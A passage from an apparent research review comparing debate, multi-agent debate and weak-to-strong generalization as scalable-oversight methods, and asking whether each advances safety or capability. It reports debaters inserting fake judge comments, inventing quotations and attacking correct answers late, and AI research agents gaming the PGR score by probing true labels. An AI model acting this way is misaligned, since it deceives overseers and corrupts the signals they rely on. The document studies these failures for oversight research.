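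*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tests a form of debate in which one model proposes a solution to a coding or logic problem and a critic says whether it agrees. Neither has to defend a view it thinks is false. The judge's score for telling right solutions from wrong ones rose by 7 to 16 percentage points in three of five pairings of models and didn't change in the other two. Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at spotting wrong solutions and the judge checked the critic's claims. A single critique gave nearly all the benefit. The researchers say five pairings are too few to establish a rule, but the result suggests that a company could get better training labels from a much simpler process than a full debate.

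In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) chose unfamiliar scientific topics and arranged for about half the judges to begin with a false belief. People's accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after they read a debate, which is still not far above the 50% that guessing would give. Consultancy didn't help. Results for AI judges were mixed. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though that could be chance. These experiments also measured the judge's accuracy. They matter for safety because a company that trains with debate will probably use AI judges for nearly all the judging.

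### Training with debate

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, measured both the judge's accuracy and the debater's ability. They trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model on competition-style mathematics, with the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as the judge. One debater, Alice, solved a problem, the other, Bob, argued that her solution was wrong, and the judge decided whether her final answer was right. They compared this with training Alice on the same judge's verdicts without Bob, and with training her on the known correct answers.

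| Source of Alice's reward | Best accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge after Bob's critique | 74.7% |
| Known correct answers | 77.3% |

Debate closed about 45% of the gap between training on the judge alone (72.6) and training on correct answers (77.3), reaching 74.7. The model became better at mathematics, so debate had a capability externality.

The judge was also harder to fool with Bob present. Without Bob, Alice learned to add fake comments from the judge to her solutions, and she did so in about 90% of them by the time training was 30% complete. The judge's verdicts became less reliable, and Alice's accuracy fell after its peak. With Bob, the verdicts stayed reliable for much longer and her accuracy held up.

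The difference of 2.1 points probably understates the capability gain in practice. On a task with no known answers, a developer couldn't tell when performance peaked and might train well past that point. Debate would then prevent a larger loss. But the loss comes from reward hacking, so the same mechanism produces both the safety gain and much of the capability gain, and it would be hard to keep one without the other.

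Self-play didn't lead to runaway improvement. When Kenton and colleagues matched debaters from different stages of training against each other, Bob stopped making consistent progress after about a quarter of the training and Alice after about 40%. Debate also had drawbacks, since only half of each batch trained Alice to solve problems and the researchers had to cut the learning rate to a quarter to keep training stable.

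Their closest test of honesty was telling Alice to give wrong answers. Training overrode the instruction, because she could win more easily by solving the problem. They call this a mild test and leave deception and scheming to later work. Bob's behaviour was less reassuring. When they weakened the judge, he invented quotations and errors, and the judge often believed him. Even with the normal judge, he learned to quibble with correct solutions despite an instruction to confirm them. In early runs without a word limit, he won almost every debate by writing long critiques. Kenton and colleagues think that debaters will learn to exploit the judge unless developers restrict them.

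In concurrent work that Kenton and colleagues discuss, Wells and colleagues trained two debaters, a solver and a critic, on easier mathematics with a weak judge. The critic learned to denounce correct solutions so forcefully that the judge increasingly rejected them. Sometimes it agreed with a solution at first and attacked it only in the last turn, when the solver could no longer reply. The solver's accuracy still kept rising. This is the worst combination for safety, because the model became more capable while the oversight got worse.

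Instead of training debaters, *Debate with Self-Play Best-of-N Optimization* (Arcadia Alignment, 2026) sampled many solutions, critiques and replies and kept the ones that did best with the judge, which takes less compute. It measured the accuracy of the chosen solutions, which is closer to debater ability than to honesty. Selecting on the judge's opinion alone sometimes made solutions worse, and adding a critic prevented this. On two of three sets of problems, debate also beat giving the solver an equal amount of extra text to think in, but the extra thinking worked better on formal proofs.

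In Arcadia Alignment's tests, choosing the most effective critiques made no detectable difference, so an ordinary critic was good enough. Kenton and colleagues found the opposite in preliminary runs, where critics that didn't learn alongside Alice gave no advantage. The conflict may arise because Arcadia Alignment used only 28 questions in its main tests and applied much less pressure than real training does. If Arcadia Alignment's result is right, developers could get most of the capability gain from a simple critic and would have little commercial reason to train the honest, skilled opponents that debate's safety argument depends on.

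### Multi-agent debate and majority voting

"Debate" also refers to a way of getting better answers from trained models, which Du and colleagues introduced in *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (2023). Several copies of a model answer a question, then read each other's answers and revise their own for a few rounds. The copies don't compete or try to persuade a judge. The aim is accuracy, so this is capability work, and its results help show how much capability is gained when copies work together at answer time.

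A fair comparison has to allow for the extra computation. Three agents in three rounds produce nine answers, so the alternative is to ask one model nine times and take the most common answer. If a model is right 60% of the time on yes-or-no questions and its errors are independent, nine votes alone raise its accuracy to 73%.

Debate has little advantage over that alternative. *Debate or Vote* (2025) attributes most of debate's gains to voting, which by itself raised one small model's average score from 72.1% to 76.9%. *Beyond Symmetric Agents* (2026), which covers 23 small models, found that debate beats a single answer but not nine independent answers. *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases* (2026) reports that debate only slightly beats voting on average. More rounds of discussion can also lower accuracy, as *Voting or Consensus?* (2025) reports. In *The Cost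 of Consensus* (2026), Bertalanič and Fortuna found that debating models often adopted the majority's answer uncritically. Their debates used 2.1 to 3.4 times as much text as letting each model correct itself, for equal or lower accuracy.

Debate sometimes beats voting with the same number of model calls. In *MADIAVE* (2025), agents infer facts about products that the listing doesn't state. When each method used ten calls to GPT-4o, debate scored 87.9% and voting 86.7%.

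On questions with short answers, multi-agent debate adds perhaps a percentage point to what a company could already get by voting, and often nothing. Voting doesn't work on nine research plans that all differ, so debate might add more on open-ended work, which these experiments didn't test. They also provide little evidence about training, where even a small improvement in labels can accumulate.

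### Are the question sets only test beds?

Ren and colleagues criticize this research more broadly. Its experiments often use QuALITY or GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, which had capabilities correlations of 88.8% and 77.7% respectively. By their reasoning, an oversight method that raises scores on these benchmarks is capability work labeled as safety work.

Defenders can reply that the question sets are only test beds. The correlations describe models that answer the questions themselves, while oversight researchers want to know how much a weak judge improves with help. In the experiment by Khan and colleagues, the debaters had the passage and could often have answered correctly. Debate raised human judges' accuracy from 60% to 88%, which gave people a better way to check an AI but didn't enable the AI to answer any new question. The charge therefore fails against experiments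 that measure only the judge's improvement.

The argument is stronger once the judge's verdicts become training rewards. Kenton and colleagues measured success partly by how many mathematics problems the trained model solved, which is a measure of capability regardless of the work's purpose. They also reported how reliable the judge was, which a bigger model wouldn't automatically improve. In their baseline, the judge became less reliable as the model learned to exploit it.

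This reply is weaker if the judge's improvement also rises with capability, as it may. Khan and colleagues found that more persuasive debaters made judges more accurate. Supporters of debate welcome this result, but it looks bad under the correlation test, since a company could improve its oversight score just by training stronger debaters. Researchers can separate the effect of debate from that of capability by keeping the judge and debaters the same and changing only the method. Suppose a judge is right 50% of the time alone, 55% with one adviser and 70% with two debaters. Debate then adds 15 points over a single adviser. If stronger models raise accuracy to 65% with one adviser and 80% with two debaters, oversight is better but debate contributes no more than before.

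Even then, a test bed can be easier than the real problem. A judge who hasn't read a story can learn the missing fact from a quotation, but a person who doesn't understand a proof is harder to help.

### An experiment that could settle it

To find out whether debate training makes models safer or only more capable, researchers would need to compare how often a model trained with debate and an equally capable model trained in the usual way mislead a judge. They could start both from the same base model, save copies throughout training and choose a pair with the same accuracy on the training task and the same scores on general tests. Kenton and colleagues could have made such a pair, because their debate-trained model must have passed through 72.6% accuracy, where their ordinary model peaked.

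Both models would then answer new questions and explain their answers to a judge that was not used to train either model. No critic should take part, because developers intend to use the trained model without one. The main measure would be how often the judge accepts a wrong answer. Suppose each model gets 700 of 1,000 questions right. If the judge accepts 150 of the ordinary model's 300 wrong answers and 60 of the debate-trained model's, debate has cut the share of wrong answers accepted from 50% to 20% at equal capability. If the judge accepts about 150 from each, debate has no safety advantage on this measure. With samples of this size, chance would rarely produce a difference of more than about eight percentage points.

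A wrong answer can be an honest mistake, so the researchers would also need questions that both models answer correctly when there is no reward for lying. They could then offer a reward for convincing the judge of something false and count how often each model tries to do so. Debate training might make this dishonesty worse, since it gives a model a lot of practice at persuasion. None of the experiments above made this comparison.

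### The five tests applied

Debate training fails the strict standard on correlation with capability because it made a model better at mathematics. It is still unclear whether it meets the standard of differential progress. The judge's reliability and the model's accuracy both improved, but there is no common scale for comparing them, and Kenton and colleagues didn't report the effect on general capability. Amplification does worse because its only evidence comes from toy problems on which its designers measured only ability.

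Scaling favours both methods because a stronger model can make errors that a given judge is less able to see, so greater capability won't solve the problem of supervising it unless judges improve as well. Elasky and colleagues cite 2025 work by Engels and colleagues, which found that debate had the highest success rate of four oversight methods at a fixed gap in ability, but that every method did worse as the overseen model grew stronger. Kenton and colleagues found that a weaker judge was easier to exploit, and that an extra round of debate made up for much of the difference. The supervision problem is therefore likely to last, but these methods may become less effective as models grow stronger.

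Both methods would be commercially useful if they worked well. Companies already know how to train on mathematics and code, where a program can check the result, and would pay for good rewards in research, writing and other work that is hard to check. Multi-agent debate at answer time improves answers to simple questions only slightly. Most of the commercial value would come from training, and Google DeepMind's interest suggests that at least one large developer sees some promise there. A company would mainly want the solver's answers to improve, and would care less that the critic lied along the way unless the lies eventually made the answers worse.

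The counterfactual test gives different results for 2018 and 2026. Few people were working on either idea in 2018, so the early papers probably brought the methods forward by years. But models were then too weak to use them, and any effect on capability came much later. Companies now need better rewards and often use AI judges, so if one researcher didn't build a more accurate critic, somebody else probably would soon. Finding out when critics deceive judges, testing debate with human judges and running the matched comparison are less replaceable, because they don't directly improve a product.

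The overhang argument weakly supports using teams of model copies, since they bring out abilities that models already have. On simple questions, majority voting already brings out much of this ability, so debate has less to add. The argument is weaker for training by debate or amplification, because training also creates new abilities, and in amplification each improved model helps train the next.

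## Weak-to-strong generalization and the charge that it is label-efficient learning

Researchers studying weak-to-strong generalization leave the supervisor's judgements as they are, whereas debate and amplification try to improve them. Critics object that learning from a supervisor that is often wrong is an old problem in machine learning, and that solving it would mostly make capable models cheaper to train.

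### The set-up

The research began at OpenAI. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, imagined a future model that writes a million lines of code too complicated for people to check. People would still want to know whether the code did what the user asked and whether it was safe to run. No such model existed to experiment on, so they let a small model play the part of the people:

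1. Train a small model on a task with true labels, then have it label new examples. These weak labels include its mistakes.
2. Train a large model, the student, on the weak labels.
3. Train another copy of the large model on true labels. Its performance is the ceiling.

They scored the student by the performance gap recovered (PGR):

PGR = (weak-to-strong − weak) / (ceiling − weak)

If the supervisor is right 60% of the time, the student 75% and the ceiling model 90%, PGR is 15/30, or 50%. A student that only matches its supervisor scores zero, and a worse one scores below zero. A more accurate student doesn't always have a higher PGR, because its ceiling may be higher too. With the same supervisor, a bigger student that reached 78% when its ceiling was 98% would have a PGR of 18/38, or 47%.

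Perfect imitation of the supervisor would also give a PGR of zero, so the method works only if the student does not copy all of the supervisor's errors. Burns and colleagues thought this might happen because a large pretrained model already has a good internal representation of, say, whether a piece of code works. The weak labels then only have to indicate which task the model should perform.

### Results from 2023

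Burns and colleagues used models from the GPT-4 family, the largest of which took about ten million times as much computation to train as the smallest. They tested them on 22 language tasks, chess puzzles, and reward modelling, in which the model predicts which of two ChatGPT answers people preferred.

| Task | PGR with ordinary training on weak labels | What helped |
|---|---|---|
| Language tasks | About 50% when a GPT-2-level model supervised GPT-4 | A confidence loss |
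| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the smallest supervisors, above 40% when the two models were close in size | Training a chain of models, each supervising a slightly larger one |
| Reward modelling | About 10%, and almost never above 20% | Extra training on the text of the conversations, without the preferences |

The confidence loss moves the student's training target towards the student's own predictions. In its simplest form, the target is the average of the weak label and the student's current answer, with that answer first rounded to 1 for yes or 0 for no. Suppose the supervisor gives "yes" a probability of 70% and the student gives it less than 50%. With equal weights, the target is (0.7 + 0)/2, or 35%, so training now pushes the student towards "no". For the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the confidence loss raised the typical PGR on language tasks from about 25% to nearly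 80%. It helped much less when the two models were similar in size.

Students learned some of their supervisors' mistakes. In reward modelling with a large gap between student and supervisor, accuracy often rose, then fell before the student had finished one pass through the training data. Stopping at peak accuracy would have raised PGR by about 5 percentage points in reward modelling and 15 on language tasks, but finding the peak requires true labels.

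Reward modelling is the task closest to how companies align chatbots, and it had the worst results. Burns and colleagues concluded that RLHF will probably work poorly on superhuman models without new methods, and they didn't recommend using their own methods in products yet.

They also conceded two ways in which their experiments may be easier than the real problem. First, future models will probably be very good at predicting what people think, so they may easily copy human mistakes, whereas nobody had trained the students to predict what small models say. In the experiments, larger students copied their supervisors' mistakes less often than smaller students did. Second, the pretraining data contained plenty of human-level answers to similar questions, and no such data will exist for superhuman abilities. In a small test of this second worry, an old image classifier supervised a newer model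 that had learned from pictures without labels, and the student still did much better than its supervisor.

EleutherAI, a research group that works with open models, repeated the language experiments with a supervisor of half a billion parameters and a student of 8 billion. The student beat the supervisor on all 21 datasets where improvement was possible. On three other datasets, all of moral judgements, every model scored almost perfectly, so they couldn't test this. The results were weaker for methods meant to improve on ordinary training. The confidence loss beat ordinary training on 16 of the 21 datasets, which could be chance, and several other methods did worse than ordinary training on many datasets. The original paper had also found little benefit from the confidence loss at about these sizes.

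### The charge

The argument against counting this as safety research has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Training on a weaker model's labels is learning from noisy labels, which machine learning researchers have studied for many years.
2. The measure of success is accuracy on the task.
3. Any improvement is therefore a cheaper way to get a capable model.

Burns and colleagues accept most of the first premise. They call their problem "a special type of weakly supervised learning", meaning learning from unreliable labels. They say the confidence loss is closely related to an established technique in semi-supervised learning, where only some examples have labels, and they expect more methods from that field to apply to their problem.

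Later researchers have borrowed from it directly. Lang, Huang and Li (2026), in *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, train the student to predict whether it knows the answer to a question. If it probably does, they use its own answer as the label. If not, they adjust the weak label towards the labels of similar questions:

new label = 0.9 × weak label + 0.1 × weighted average of nearby labels

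If the weak label is 1 ("correct") and the nearby labels average 0.2, the new label is 0.92. This is graph smoothing, which relies on the standard assumption in semi-supervised learning that similar examples usually have the same label. The three tests covered science questions, reading comprehension and common sense. On the common-sense questions, with a supervisor of 1.8 billion parameters and a student of 14 billion, the full method raised PGR from 21% to 45%, and removing the smoothing lowered it to 38%. The student's accuracy rose from 81.4% to 83.9%, an improvement that any developer would want.

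Burns and colleagues list it as an advantage that success would be useful "even before we develop superhuman models", since it would make present models more convenient to align. Mallen and Belrose (2024) are more explicit. In *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*, they define scalable oversight as reducing the cost of high-quality supervision and describe their subject as the microeconomics of labels. By that definition, label efficiency is the purpose of the research rather than a side effect.

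### Three replies

Defenders can answer that the research is meant for tasks where nobody can provide true labels, such as judging code that no expert can evaluate, rather than tasks where expert labels are merely expensive. This is a real difference in aim, but it is harder to see in the experiments. Nearly all of them use tasks with known answers, because researchers need those answers to calculate PGR.

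The reply also strengthens the capability concern, because a method that worked on tasks nobody can label would let companies train models to do things they can't train them to do now. That is a larger capability gain than needing fewer labels. Whether the method favours safety would then depend on what the model is trained to judge. A model that can reliably tell whether code will harm its user makes a good safety check, but the same method might also teach a model to tell which of two chip designs is faster.

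The second reply is that a supervisor's errors are systematic. Suppose a supervisor is right about each question 70% of the time and its errors are random. A student that takes the majority label among 11 similar questions will be right about 92% of the time, so random noise is fairly easy to remove. But if the supervisor always approves code with confident comments, it will make the same mistake on all 11 questions, and the majority will be wrong too. Graph smoothing would then spread the error to neighbours that had the right label.

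Burns and colleagues note that errors which depend on the example are much harder to deal with than uniform noise. But researchers who work on noisy labels also study such errors, and others study biased training data. This difference therefore makes weak-to-strong research a difficult part of an existing field rather than a separate one.

The third reply is that the method elicits knowledge the student model already has rather than teaching it anything new. If a model can detect a security flaw in its code but doesn't mention it, getting it to report the flaw makes it more honest without making it more capable.

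This is the best of the three replies, but customers can't benefit from an ability that nobody can get a model to use, so eliciting it still makes the product more capable. It is also unclear how much of the gap reflects knowledge the student already had. The ceiling model trains on thousands of true labels and may learn something new from them, so the ceiling may overstate what the student knew at the start. EleutherAI suspects that ordinary weak-to-strong training already elicits nearly everything its student knew about these tasks. On many tasks, putting five correctly labelled examples in the prompt worked about as well as full training for the largest models Burns and colleagues tested. Knowledge this easy to elicit is a poor proxy for knowledge that a superhuman model might not reveal.

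### When a few good labels do as well

If good labels exist but are expensive, a developer can buy a few of them instead of many bad ones. Mallen and Belrose compared these options by pricing a true label at $1 and a weak one at 10 cents. (The dollars are fictitious, since a true label for the tasks they have in mind would cost far more.) They trained the student on weak labels first and true labels second, and looked for the best way to divide each budget:

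| Budget | Best accuracy | Share of labels that should be weak |
|---|---|---|
| $17 | 60% | All |
| $65 | 70% | All |
| $257 | 77% | 90% |
| $1,025 | 82% | 30% |
| $4,097 | 87% | None |

With a budget of $257, the best split is roughly 1,200 weak labels and 135 true ones. The weak labels improve the student until more of them add little, and the true labels then correct it. With a large enough budget, weak labels are not worth buying. Adding two worked examples to each prompt raised accuracy by up to five points for the same budget, and it hardly mattered whether the labels in those examples were right.

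Larger student models needed fewer true labels. On MMLU questions, 256 or even 1,024 true labels didn't reliably elicit the knowledge of a model with 8 billion parameters, but they elicited most of the knowledge of one with 70 billion. GPT-4o mini reached 92% accuracy with about ten true labels, although OpenAI's earlier training may have prepared it for such questions. Mallen and Belrose call the evidence for this trend weak, but if it holds, a developer with a very large model and a few dozen trustworthy labels has little need for weak labels.

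That weakens both the charge and the case for the research. Better weak-to-strong methods would save such a developer little money, so they would hardly speed up capability on tasks where experts can supply some labels. They would hardly improve safety on those tasks either. The methods matter most where developers can't get even a few dozen trustworthy labels.

Another option is to label only the easy questions. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks* (2024) compares models trained on easy questions, such as those for eight-year-olds, with models trained on hard ones, and tests both on hard questions. Training on easy data recovered 70% to 100% of the gap between a model with no training on the task and one trained on hard data. PGR measures the gap from the supervisor's performance instead, so the two percentages aren't comparable. If labels for hard questions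 were noisier or more expensive, easy data could give better results than hard data.

This result is hopeful for safety researchers because people could label the cases they understand and rely on the model to generalize to those they don't. But the benefit may shrink when the hard questions are much harder than the easy ones, and the models may have seen some of the hard questions in pretraining. The test questions also had to be ones that people can answer, so the results can't show what happens with unsolved scientific problems.

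### What theory says about weak labels

Mathematical work on weak-to-strong training explains how a student can outperform its supervisor and when it can't. Much of this work supports the first premise of the charge, because its explanations come from general learning theory and don't mention safety.

*From Linear to Nonlinear* (Oh, Song and Yun, 2025) studies simple image classifiers. Suppose a picture of a dog can show an easy clue, the face, a hard clue, the tail, or both. The supervisor can recognise only faces, so it guesses when it sees only a tail. But many pictures show both, and the supervisor labels these correctly because of the face. A student that can recognise tails can learn from these pictures that tails also mean "dog", and can then correct the supervisor on pictures without faces. With plenty of data, this correction happens early in training. If training continues until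 the student fits all the supervisor's labels, it also learns the mistakes in them and loses most of the benefit.

The explanation depends on easy and hard clues appearing together. If a dangerous kind of code never had a sign people could recognise, the student would have no correctly labelled examples of it.

Another approach treats weak-to-strong training as transfer learning, in which a model applies what it learned in one setting to another. In *A Transfer Learning Framework for Weak to Strong Generalization*, Somerstep, Maia Polo and colleagues (2025) prove that a student trained directly on a biased supervisor's answers keeps some of the bias. In one example, they trained GPT-3.5 to talk like a pirate, using answers from a weak supervisor that could do the voice but got facts wrong. The supervisor said, for instance, that John Wayne played Billy the Kid in a film that actually starred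 Paul Newman. After this training, GPT-3.5 could no longer fulfil a simple request for rhymes.

Their alternative, called refinement, was to show GPT-3.5 some of the pirate answers and then have it answer the question itself. GPT-3.5 picked up the style and named the right actor. Developers can then train the model on these improved answers.

*Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (Somerstep, Ritov and colleagues, 2025), a second paper by an overlapping group, proves that in a more general version of the framework, both direct training and refinement leave an error that more data can't remove. For example, if the weak examples lead the student to assign only 90% probability to the pirate style being correct, about one in ten of its new answers will be in the wrong style, however many questions it answers. The paper also describes a procedure that avoids this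 error, but calls it idealised and possibly impractical for real tasks. The proof leaves room for refinement to be useful, but it means that, in this framework, the refined labels will generally differ from the ones people wanted. The framework's assumptions may not fit real models well.

The most recent theory concerns which supervisors to use. Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, prove that a supervisor's accuracy can be a bad guide to how much a student will learn from it. A student passes on only the errors that it is able to represent. In the simplest case,

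student's error = error it would have with true labels + supervisor's error that it inherits

In one of their examples, the supervisors in two situations both have an average error of 5, but the student's error is 3 in the first and 6 in the second. If the student would have an error of 2 when trained on true labels, then it inherited 1 unit of error from the supervisor in the first situation and 4 in the second. So a supervisor that makes big mistakes the student can't copy may be a better teacher than a more accurate one.

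Li and Cai also prove that nobody can predict from unlabelled data alone whether training will help. They construct two situations that look identical without true labels but in which the best choice of supervisor is reversed, so any prediction rule is no better than a coin toss in at least one of them. A limited number of true labels solves the problem. With five supervisors, there are at most four unknown quantities to estimate, however large the student is. The proofs cover only students whose predictions depend linearly on the labels, which excludes full training of a language model.

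This result weakens the reply about tasks with no true labels, because it suggests that weak-to-strong methods still need a few trustworthy labels on the tasks they are meant for. EleutherAI reached a similar conclusion from experiments, arguing that people would have to check, with something more reliable than ordinary human supervision, that a model had generalised in the right way. Debate might provide some of the trustworthy labels.

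Very little of this work uses data about safety. One exception, a study from April 2026, tested four ways of training a strong model with weak supervision, using people's judgements of helpful and harmful answers. It counted cases where the strong model was confidently wrong while the weak one was unsure, because a supervisor is least likely to catch these errors. The best warning sign among those tested was high variance in the strong model's confidence. Average accuracy can't reveal such errors, since two strong models with the same accuracy may differ greatly in how many of their mistakes the supervisor can't detect.

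### AI agents on the same problem

Weak-to-strong training is easy to hand over to AI agents because a single score, PGR, measures success. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave the problem to nine agents built on Claude Opus 4.6. A student model with 4 billion parameters had to predict which of two chat answers people preferred, with a supervisor of half a billion parameters. Two of the researchers had reached a PGR of 0.23 after seven days of tuning existing methods. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, for about $18,000.

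Several of the agents' methods belong to the noisy-label tradition. One estimated how often the supervisor was wrong on different kinds of example, then calculated the most probable true label, and reached a PGR of 0.78. Another kept the half of the examples that scored best on measures such as agreement with the labels of similar examples, and reached 0.75. The agents' best method also worked on mathematics, where it reached 0.94, but less well on code, where it reached 0.47. Anthropic reports that the second-best method made results on code worse.

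The 0.97 is less impressive than it looks because the agents used true labels to choose between methods, though not to train the student. They could submit predictions as often as they liked and see the resulting PGR, which the system calculated from true labels. Nobody will have such a score for tasks that people can't judge. Some agents worked out individual labels by changing one prediction at a time and watching the score. Others found that the most common answer to a maths problem was usually right, or ran the code to see whether it worked. Anthropic says it detected and disqualified these entries.

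The shortcuts are relevant to the charge because they raised PGR without using the supervisor's labels or the student's knowledge. A high PGR shows that the final predictions were accurate, but not how they were produced.

In the trial on a commercial model mentioned earlier, the error-estimating method improved Claude Sonnet 4 by half a percentage point, which was not significant. Wen and colleagues suspect that they didn't elicit enough of the model's own judgments for the method to use, and they tried only one simple way of eliciting them. For now, the result is a reason to doubt that a large PGR on small models means a large gain in safety or capability for a commercial one.

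Anthropic chose the problem because a general solution could let researchers train agents to judge vaguer work, such as how well somebody has planned a research project. That would help with safety research that has no clear score, but it would help just as much with planning research on faster chips or larger models.

### A result that would separate the two readings

If weak-to-strong research is label-efficient learning, its methods should work best when the supervisor's errors are random. If it instead helps people supervise models more knowledgeable than they are, its methods should work when the supervisor is consistently wrong and the student has the knowledge to answer correctly.

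Researchers could test this with 1,000 questions that the student answers correctly after training on true labels. They would prepare two supervisors, each wrong about 300 of the questions. One would make its mistakes at random, and the other would make them on false answers that sound persuasive to people. These are invented results, showing how many questions the student gets wrong:

| | Random errors | Persuasive errors |
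|---|---|---|
| Standard noisy-label method | 90 | 280 |
| New method, if it is only label-efficient | 60 | 270 |
| New method, if it overcomes the supervisor's bias | 90 | 120 |

The second-row method is a better way to clean up labels. The third-row method is no better at that, but it gets the student to give its own answer where people would have been fooled. For a fair test, the researchers would have to choose the method and all its settings without looking at the true labels. They should also include, for comparison, a student trained on the few good labels that the same money would buy.

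Even with a result like the third row, the method could have a capability externality, because companies also want to remove persuasive errors from their training data. The researchers would still need to use the method for something that bears on safety, such as a reward model that penalises hidden flaws, and train a chatbot against it. Burns and colleagues list resistance to this kind of optimisation as an open question. If the chatbot then concealed fewer flaws than an equally capable one trained in the usual way, the method would have improved safety more than capability. None of the experiments above included this test.

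### The five tests, from 2023 to 2026

PGR does better on the correlation test than its critics might expect. It compares a student with a copy of itself, which is the kind of control for capability that Ren and colleagues recommend. As a result, a company can't reliably raise PGR just by training a larger model. In 2023, PGR rose with the student's size on language tasks but fell on chess. However, a method that raises PGR on science questions also makes the student more accurate on them, so the method fails the strict standard of no capability externality.

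The easy version of the problem is disappearing as models scale. Larger models need fewer good labels, and the largest often need only a few examples in the prompt. The hard version will probably get worse, because the gap between people and models will widen and models will get better at predicting what people want to hear. The scaling test therefore supports research on persuasive errors but makes research on ordinary questions with known answers hard to justify.

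These methods have less commercial value than the charge suggests. Developers who can buy a few hundred expert labels have little need for the methods, and results on commercial models are mixed. Somerstep and colleagues used refinement to improve GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o mini on tasks such as mathematical reasoning, but the agents' method brought no clear gain on Claude Sonnet 4. The methods would be very valuable if they worked on tasks that nobody can label, because they would give companies a training signal for long research projects and business decisions.

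General improvements in PGR do poorly on the counterfactual test. Learning from noisy labels was an active field before 2023, and researchers outside AI safety had already trained students at least as capable as their teachers. A company can now have agents search for methods that raise PGR for $18,000 in less than a week, so a safety researcher who finds one has probably sped up its discovery very little. Agents are less likely to replace the people who design the tests, because an agent needs a score to work towards and somebody has to check that the score measures the right thing. Safety researchers' time is better spent collecting realistic human errors and finding ways to check a student when there are almost no true labels.

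The overhang argument applies more directly here than to the other techniques, because weak-to-strong generalization aims to get models to use what they already know. On tasks with some good labels, developers can already bring out most of that knowledge, so little unused knowledge is likely to accumulate. But an overhang could build up on tasks that nobody can label, where a model might have abilities far beyond anything its developers had seen. A method that worked on such tasks could use up the overhang while models are weaker, but there is no good evidence yet that any weak-to-strong method does this.
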